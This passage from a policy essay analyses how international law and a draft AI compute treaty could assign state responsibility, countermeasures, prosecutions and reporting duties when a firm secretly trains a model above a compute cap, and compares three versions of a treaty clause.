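Deleting the model is the closest thing to restitution. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar in 2021, when it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. But a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could rarely be sure that they had found every copy. If the firm has published the model, deleting every copy is practically impossible. Investigators should seal a copy of the model and the training logs before anyone deletes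 anything, because this evidence may show who wanted the training run.

Surrendering the chips would do more to prevent another training run than to undo this one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues generally lets owners keep their chips at monitored sites, but its Executive Council can require a state to give up hardware after a violation.

Compensation requires a loss. Suppose someone uses the model in a cyberattack that costs another country, D, $500 million. D would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a state's wrongful act and that loss, and the court refused in 2025 to presume such a link. However, a state can't avoid paying compensation merely because someone else also contributed to the damage. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to pay Britain's entire claim of about £844,000, although the court never found that Albania had laid the mines. C would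 be in a similar position if it knew about the run and could have cut the power. Compensation can also take decades. The court set the amount in *Corfu Channel* in 1949, and the two countries didn't complete a settlement until 1996.

### Who may complain if nobody is hurt

A hidden run may harm no particular country. Under Article 48, any member can still complain if the duty protects a collective interest of the group, as a compute cap would. It can demand that the state stop the violation, guarantee not to repeat it, and make reparation to victims, but it can't claim money for itself. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, although the alleged crimes had not specially affected The Gambia. A small member with no AI industry could therefore bring a claim against C if C had accepted a court's jurisdiction.

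However, the articles clearly allow only an injured state to take countermeasures. Article 42 treats every member as injured if a violation radically changes the position of all of them. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each side gives up weapons only because the others do. A secret programme by A to overtake its rivals would probably meet that test, but C's failure to notice 2,000 chips probably wouldn't, unless it was part of a wider collapse of supervision.

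Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, referring only to "lawful measures". Western states acted without a settled answer in 2022, when they froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves even though they had not been attacked themselves.

### The limits on countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a legal obligation but is allowed because it puts pressure on a state that broke one first. For example, members might suspend a technology-sharing agreement with A. Articles 49 to 53 impose several conditions:

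- The target must be a state that is actually responsible, and the purpose must be to make it comply.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must end when the responsible state has met its obligations. The injured state must also suspend it if the violation has stopped and a court with binding powers is considering the dispute.

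Under the first condition, a government that suspends its obligations to C is itself in breach if C turns out to have done nothing wrong.

A's rival also couldn't respond with a giant training run of its own. Countermeasures suspend duties towards the wrongdoer, but the rival owes compliance with the cap to every member, and a finished model is hard to undo. The rival might instead try to suspend the treaty, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows when one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. But a firm's crime isn't in itself a breach by a party. A finding that A met its own obligations would therefore also remove this ground for abandoning the cap.

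A government can put some kinds of pressure on C without finding it responsible. For example, a government that has not promised to sell chips to C can stop selling them. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and many of the penalties the United States has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion would qualify.

### Acting against the firm

Governments can pursue the firm whether or not they hold any state responsible. C can prosecute it because the training run took place there. A can prosecute it because the firm is based there, if A's law covers training abroad. B can charge the buyer if the buyer lied to B's officials. Scher and colleagues would require each state to punish restricted AI research severely enough to deter it. A law against excessive training would need penalties at least as strong, and they would have to apply to managers as well as the company,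 because the company may have no money left.

Prosecution is harder for an outside government. It can sometimes make conduct abroad a crime, particularly if the conduct affects its own territory or security, but it can't arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both places, and many states don't hand over their own citizens. In the Volkswagen emissions case, US agents arrested one manager, Oliver Schmidt, at Miami airport in 2017, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, whose constitution doesn't allow it to extradite its citizens to the United States.

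An arrest can also turn a company's case into a dispute between governments. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. US prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later China detained two Canadians. It freed them in September 2021 as Meng was flying home.

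Sanctions are quicker than prosecution because a government doesn't need a criminal trial to freeze a firm's assets or forbid its own companies to deal with the firm. They have little effect on a firm that keeps its money in its home country.

Cutting off chips can halt the operations of a firm that needs a continuing supply. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then lied about disciplining the staff involved. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

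### Asking a state to prove its good faith

C's claim that it knew nothing, even if true, can't excuse what it does after another government has shown it convincing evidence. Under Article 29, its duty to comply continues even if it has already broken the treaty.

It is therefore reasonable to ask the government to halt the run and prosecute the managers, and the request also helps test whether the government was honest. An honest government loses little by agreeing, because the firm deceived it too. A government that secretly wanted the model would have to give it up and prosecute people who could testify about the government's role. Either government could deny involvement just as easily, so a denial is much weaker evidence.

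The test can mislead. A guilty government could let the firm copy the model abroad before sending in the police, or pardon the one manager who takes the blame, as Pakistan pardoned A.Q. Khan. But an innocent government may lose its case in an independent court. Other members should therefore give most weight to steps the government controls, such as how quickly it stopped the chips, whether it preserved the logs and whether it let outsiders interview the engineers.

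### What the draft treaty allows

Article XI, one of two procedures in the draft by Scher and colleagues, covers disputes between members. If the accused state's five-day reply doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to help. The Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions with experts. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

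Article XII defines those actions, which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A member can take them if it has credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

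The definitions make Article XII much broader than it first appears, because unauthorised AI development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. This clearly covers the hypothetical run and arguably covers an unapproved run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should rule out an attack over a run that small, but the acting state is the first to judge whether they are met.

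The Council reviews each action only afterwards, and it decides by consensus. If the United States or China attacked a data centre, it could therefore block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Either could also block a finding under Article XI that it had broken the treaty.

Neither article properly distinguishes a state's violation from a firm's. Under Article XI, the accused is always a government, even if a company committed the violation. The Council could order extra monitoring without reprimanding that government, but the draft doesn't specify when it should. Article XII covers both states and firms, but doesn't expressly distinguish a host government that ordered the run from one that overlooked it or is already acting to stop it.

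### Should it matter who did it?

Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for treating state and private training runs alike. They think superintelligence could kill everyone, and that the danger would be the same whether a ministry or a start-up built it. Proving who gave the orders can take much longer than the run. If members had to prove state involvement before they could stop a run, a government could use a front company to gain the time it needed. Scher and colleagues also argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent.

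Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Those operations targeted a government's own nuclear programme. A closer precedent for an attack on a firm is the American missile strike of August 1998 on Al-Shifa, a privately owned pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Washington said the factory was linked to nerve-gas production and Osama bin Laden. Outside experts later cast serious doubt on the evidence, and in 1999 the US Treasury released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court.

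A similar mistake over a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers over a company's crime. The policy could also make governments less honest, because C's officials have a reason to stay quiet about a hidden cluster if they expect reporting it to bring missiles. A hostile state could also plant a cluster on a rival's territory to provoke an attack.

The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but even on that view, a training run that exceeds a limit would rarely be enough. Members might consent in advance to some intrusions on their own territory, but they can't consent for a country that never joined.

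Stopping the run should be separate from punishing the state. The danger should determine how quickly the computers must stop, whoever owns them, while responsibility determines which government pays or faces countermeasures. In most cases the host state can cut the power within hours, so force against its territory isn't "necessary" unless it refuses or can't act. Some governments, including the United States, already use an "unwilling or unable" test to justify strikes on armed groups in other countries. Many states reject that test as a justification for force, but asking whether C is unwilling or unable to stop the run would at least give it a chance to act first.

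### What A, B and C would owe

Suppose investigators establish that an official in A's defence ministry ordered the run. C never asked its data centres about their customers. B had a sound system for checking large chip purchases, but the buyer used forged papers that described the chips as ordinary office servers.

| State | Finding | What it should do | What it could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The run was its own act | Hand over every copy of the model, acknowledge the order and open the ministry's laboratories to inspectors | Claims from any member and probably countermeasures |
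| B | It did all it reasonably could | Charge the buyer, help trace the $60 million and share its file | Requests for help, but no countermeasures |
| C | It failed to prevent the run | Close the cluster, correct the register and start checking data-centre customers | Claims over its own failure, and compensation if that failure caused a loss |

If the model later caused D's $500 million loss, D could pursue both A and C but couldn't collect more than $500 million in total. D's case against A would be easier, because A ordered the run. To succeed against C, D would have to show that proper checks would probably have stopped the run in time.

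Suppose the ministry's order turns out to be forged and the firm acted alone. A's case then moves to the second or third row of the opening table, depending on how well A supervised the firm's work abroad. Members that had taken countermeasures over the supposed order would have to lift them and might owe A compensation. Unlike a military strike, which can't be undone, a suspended agreement can be restored within days.

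## Writing treaty rules that leave less room for denial

The forged order would matter less if the case against A didn't depend on who ordered the training run. Under the general rules of state responsibility, an accuser has to prove that a state directed the run or was careless about it, and the accused government holds most of the files. Negotiators can write treaty rules that replace the general ones.

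| What a government might say | Clause that would answer it |
|---|---|
| A company did it | Responsibility for private training |
| Our law didn't forbid it | Compulsory criminal law, at home and abroad |
| Another state should have stopped it | Duties on both home and host states |
| We didn't know whose chips they were | Registers that name beneficial owners |
| Nobody told us | Reporting deadlines and protection for whistleblowers |
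| You can't prove we were careless | Presumptions |

### Answering for private activity as such

In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to let companies in. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows companies to operate in space but gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including private ones. The "appropriate" state must also authorise what companies do there and supervise it continuously.

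Many space lawyers take this to mean that a company's breach of the treaty counts as its state's breach, without proof of instructions or control. Under a similar rule for AI, A would be responsible for the hidden run even if every official had opposed it. A would also have to license large runs, so investigators could start by checking whether the firm had a licence.

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) requires a launching state to pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if the state was not at fault. If the object damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. A compute treaty could make a similar division by holding a state strictly liable for harm done by a secretly trained model, while requiring it to make an adequate effort to prevent the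 training run.

Liability alone would not enforce a cap, because the convention covers only death, injury and damage to property. Payment isn't certain either, since a claims commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides agreed beforehand to be bound. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million in 1981.

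In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, did roughly what the AI firm in state A did. It launched four tiny satellites on an Indian government rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had refused permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). Under Article VI the United States was still responsible for the satellites, but a state that is responsible for its firms may punish them lightly. The FCC settled for $900,000 and a long-term compliance plan, and Via Satellite (2019) reported that one FCC commissioner thought the penalty was probably too small to deter.

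Article VI also does not define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, a legal reference article, notes that the treaty doesn't explain how responsibility under Article VI relates to liability for damage under Article VII. A compute treaty should specify which states it means.

The larger problem is that governments may refuse to sign. When the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, governments did almost everything in space themselves, so they gave up little by accepting responsibility for companies. Under a compute treaty, the United States and China would have to answer for some of their most ambitious firms. They could make those firms insure against some of the liability, as the United States already does by requiring licensed launch companies to carry up to $500 million in cover for third-party claims. But insurance would only pay compensation.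 It wouldn't protect a government from countermeasures over a training run it had tried to prevent, so both countries would probably reject a pure version of this rule.

### Criminal law that reaches firms and nationals

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states. The member must pass criminal laws to enforce this ban and extend them to its nationals anywhere in the world. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, as quoted in CBW Events, is looser. It requires "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons, so governments can argue about what is necessary.

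The United States carried out its duty through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which provides for criminal penalties, forfeiture and injunctions. A similar law on AI would let a court order a firm to stop training before any trial. Under the U.S. Code, the American offence covers conduct in the United States and by US nationals abroad. A note in the Code also lets the president suspend a violator's right to export goods or technology from the United States, which a chip seller might fear more than a fine.

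A compute treaty should adapt this wording to expressly cover companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the state, because the duty to reach nationals abroad covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. The American act has a similar weakness. Its definitions, which Lexaris reprints, include corporations among "persons" but take the meaning of "national" from immigration law. A law on this model would clearly let A prosecute its own citizens for running the cluster in C, but A's power over the firm or a foreign manager would be less certain.

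Governments are also slow to pass such laws. The *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), tracks their progress. By July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, 130 of its 193 members had reported laws covering all the basic measures. Another 36 had partial laws, and 27 had none or hadn't reported any. Only 132 said their criminal law fully applied to their nationals abroad. These figures come from governments' own reports and don't show whether anyone enforces the laws.

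A compute treaty couldn't give states that long to pass their laws, but it would have more leverage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, normally only members can buy AI chips. The treaty could withhold that access until a state has passed its law.

A broad criminal law can also catch the wrong people. US prosecutors used the 1998 act against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car and mailbox of a woman having an affair with Bond's husband. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* defended the prosecution, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government in 2014. A numerical threshold makes this less likely for AI, because someone using a home computer will not reach 10^24 FLOP by accident.

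### Duties on both home and host states

Under the liability convention, launching states include the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used. When states launch jointly, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover a share from the others.

Suppose a compute treaty had the same rule and the model caused D's $500 million loss. D could claim the full amount from C. If A and C had agreed in advance that A would bear 80% of such costs, C could then recover $400 million from A. D wouldn't have to work out which government was more to blame, and A and C would each have a reason to produce evidence against the other.

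Scher and colleagues apply a related idea to banned AI research, which their draft forbids states to fund, host or facilitate. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third, and they hold each state responsible for its own part. The draft's article on training has no such provision, though one would be easy to add.

When two governments share a duty, each may leave the checking to the other. A small host state might also have to pay first for the conduct of a rich country's firm. The treaty can reduce both problems by assigning each state specific tasks. The host would count the chips and stop forbidden training runs, while the home state would add up the computation used by the firm's whole corporate group, including any the group rents abroad.

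### Registers that name the owners

The draft's register of clusters doesn't record who owns or uses the chips. A stronger register would list the legal owner, the beneficial owner, the operator and every customer renting more than 16 H100-equivalents. C would have to collect those names at least every 90 days, so it couldn't claim that it had never asked for them.

This wouldn't expose a cluster that nobody registers. So the notice that a state gives 14 days before chips move should include the same details. In the hypothetical case, B would have to find out who was behind the buyer while the 2,000 chips were still in B. If the buyer lied, B could prosecute it for the false statement without first proving who ordered the training.

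Registers could also ensure that a government is always responsible for chips in transit. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. A compute treaty could likewise keep the sending state responsible for a shipment of chips until the receiving state enters them in its own register.

Firms will object that customer lists and chip counts are trade secrets. Under the draft, the technical body must protect such secrets, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French or Malaysian developer could reasonably worry about handing its plans to the governments of its largest competitors. According to the OPCW, 127 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention reported having confidentiality laws. Such laws help, but they don't prevent sharing that the draft itself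 authorises.

The treaty could keep customers' names out of the shared register until inspectors need them. The operator would list its customers, add a long random number and run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It would submit only the code. Changing a single name would produce a different code, and the random number would prevent outsiders from checking guesses about who the customers are. If a suspicion arose, the operator would have to hand over the original file, and inspectors would check it against the code. They could then detect any change made since the code was submitted, but not whether the list was true when the operator wrote it.

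### Reporting deadlines

Under the draft, a state that "discovers" an illegal run must report and halt it, but the draft sets no deadline for the report. The word "discovers" also gives officials a reason to avoid confirming a suspicion. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty has a better trigger. A state must consult others before going ahead if it has "reason to believe" that an activity planned by its nationals would cause potentially harmful interference. A compute treaty could require a state to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a forbidden run is under way.

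Companies also need a reporting deadline, because the operator of the data centre will usually notice a violation first. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires national law to make companies and individuals report the information that the state needs for its declarations. Without a reporting law, an operator's silence is only a clue. If C's law gave cloud companies 24 hours to report a suspected violation, silence past that deadline would be an offence.

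The usual objection is that people don't report violations if they expect punishment for them. A government comparing the costs has reason to report only if

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of being exposed

If the chance of exposure is 20% and reporting would cost C the equivalent of $50 million in penalties and embarrassment, reporting is cheaper on average only if exposure would cost C more than $250 million. If prompt reporting reduced C's cost to $5 million, that threshold would fall to $25 million.

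Competition authorities already use this approach with companies. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.9 billion for running a cartel, but MAN, another member, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

Governments have had similar treatment. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. It said the government hadn't known about the experiments and had discovered them while preparing a fuller declaration of its nuclear activities. The agency's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer the country to the Security Council. The case also shows why declarations matter, since preparing one made officials ask their own laboratory what it had done.

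When a firm covertly trains a model, a compute treaty should protect the state only if the state reports the run before another government asks, does what it can to stop it and preserves the evidence. The treaty should not protect a government that ordered the run, because that government could otherwise take the finished model and then report the firm.

### Presumptions about oversight

The draft presumes that unauthorised runs aim at superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove what the developer intended. This presumption does not help establish whether a state was involved or careless, and the draft provides no way to rebut it.

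A presumption about oversight would be more useful. Once an accuser proves that a large undeclared cluster ran for weeks, the host state would have to show what it had done to find such clusters. This would reverse the burden of proof the court left on Britain in *Corfu Channel*. Baker and colleagues note that treaty members could also treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation.

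A presumption is useless if the accused state can veto the finding, as the United States and China can under the draft. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states approve inspections by majority vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong procedure may go unused if governments fear the political consequences.

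The main danger is that an honest state with poor archives will lose its case. The presumption should therefore cover only clusters large enough that a competent government would have had a fair chance of finding them.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could provide evidence that A and C would prefer not to have. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their at-risk relatives and associates. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and makes mistreating them a violation of the treaty. Members must offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. Scher and colleagues contrast this with nuclear inspections, where no treaty protects informants from their own governments.

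The draft also requires national reporting channels to work with the technical body's own channel. Drafters should make that explicit by requiring every tip to go to both at the same time. If an engineer in C reported the cluster on day 20, the technical body would have a dated copy, and C couldn't later say the message never arrived.

How well such protection works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues note. If each of n people independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

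| People who know | Chance of a report if p = 2% | Chance of a report if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 46% |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% |

These percentages are illustrative, and a firm that picks its most loyal engineers would be less likely to be exposed than the formula suggests. But the percentages show that protection matters most for small teams, where a modest rise in each person's willingness to talk could double the chance of exposure.

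Rewards might make people even more willing to report violations. Scher and colleagues left them out of the draft because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Governments may object to asylum for the same reason. A rival could also use the programme to recruit spies. It could encourage false reports too, so a tip should lead to an investigation but not decide its outcome.

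### One clause in three versions

The draft's central promise on private training is "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the thresholds. Negotiators could replace it with one of these texts:

- Effort: "Each Party shall take all necessary measures to prevent training above the thresholds on its territory, or by any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there at any time during the run."
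- Presumption: the same text, followed by "If an unregistered cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents conducts such a run for more than 30 days, any body deciding the dispute shall presume that the host and home Parties each breached this duty, unless they show that their checks were adequate. The presumption does not apply to a Party that reports the cluster within 72 hours of having reason to suspect it, and before another Party asks, and does what it can to halt the run."
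- Strict: "Each Party is responsible for any training run above the thresholds on its territory, or by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, as if it had conducted the run itself."

All three cover both A, the home state, and C, the host state. B's duty to check the sale would stay in the article on chip transfers.

| What investigators find | Effort | Presumption | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
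| C's inspection files have disappeared | The accuser must prove carelessness from other evidence | C is in breach unless it has other proof of its checks | C is responsible for the run |
| C made thorough checks, but the operator deceived its inspectors | No breach | No breach | C is responsible for the run |
| C first has reason to suspect the cluster on day 40, then reports and stops it by day 43 | C is in breach only if the accuser proves that its earlier checks were inadequate | The same, because C reported in time | C is responsible for the run |
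| A blames C and has no records of checking the firm's work abroad | The accuser must prove that A's checks were inadequate | A is in breach unless it has other proof of its checks | A is responsible for the run |

The strict version leaves the least room for argument, but it treats a deceived government like one that ordered the run. That is unfair to C. It also helps A if A is guilty, because other members would have less reason to keep looking for evidence of an order if A would face the same finding for failing to notice the run.

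The presumption version is the best compromise. It changes the result mainly when a government can't or won't show its records, which is when denial works best under the effort version. A government that checks properly and keeps proof faces little risk under it. Washington and Beijing would also find it easier to accept than strict responsibility, though they might still object to letting anyone else judge their checks.

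The numbers in the presumption come from the draft's threshold for the ban, 10^24 FLOP, which is about what 1,000 H100s perform in 30 days at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments can reliably find clusters of that size, so a lower number of chips would be hard to defend at first. The technical body would have to reconsider the number as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become more dangerous.

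A firm could respond by using only 900 chips. The hypothetical run would then take almost 11 months instead of 146 days, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose it. But the presumption would not apply, so an accuser would have to prove carelessness.
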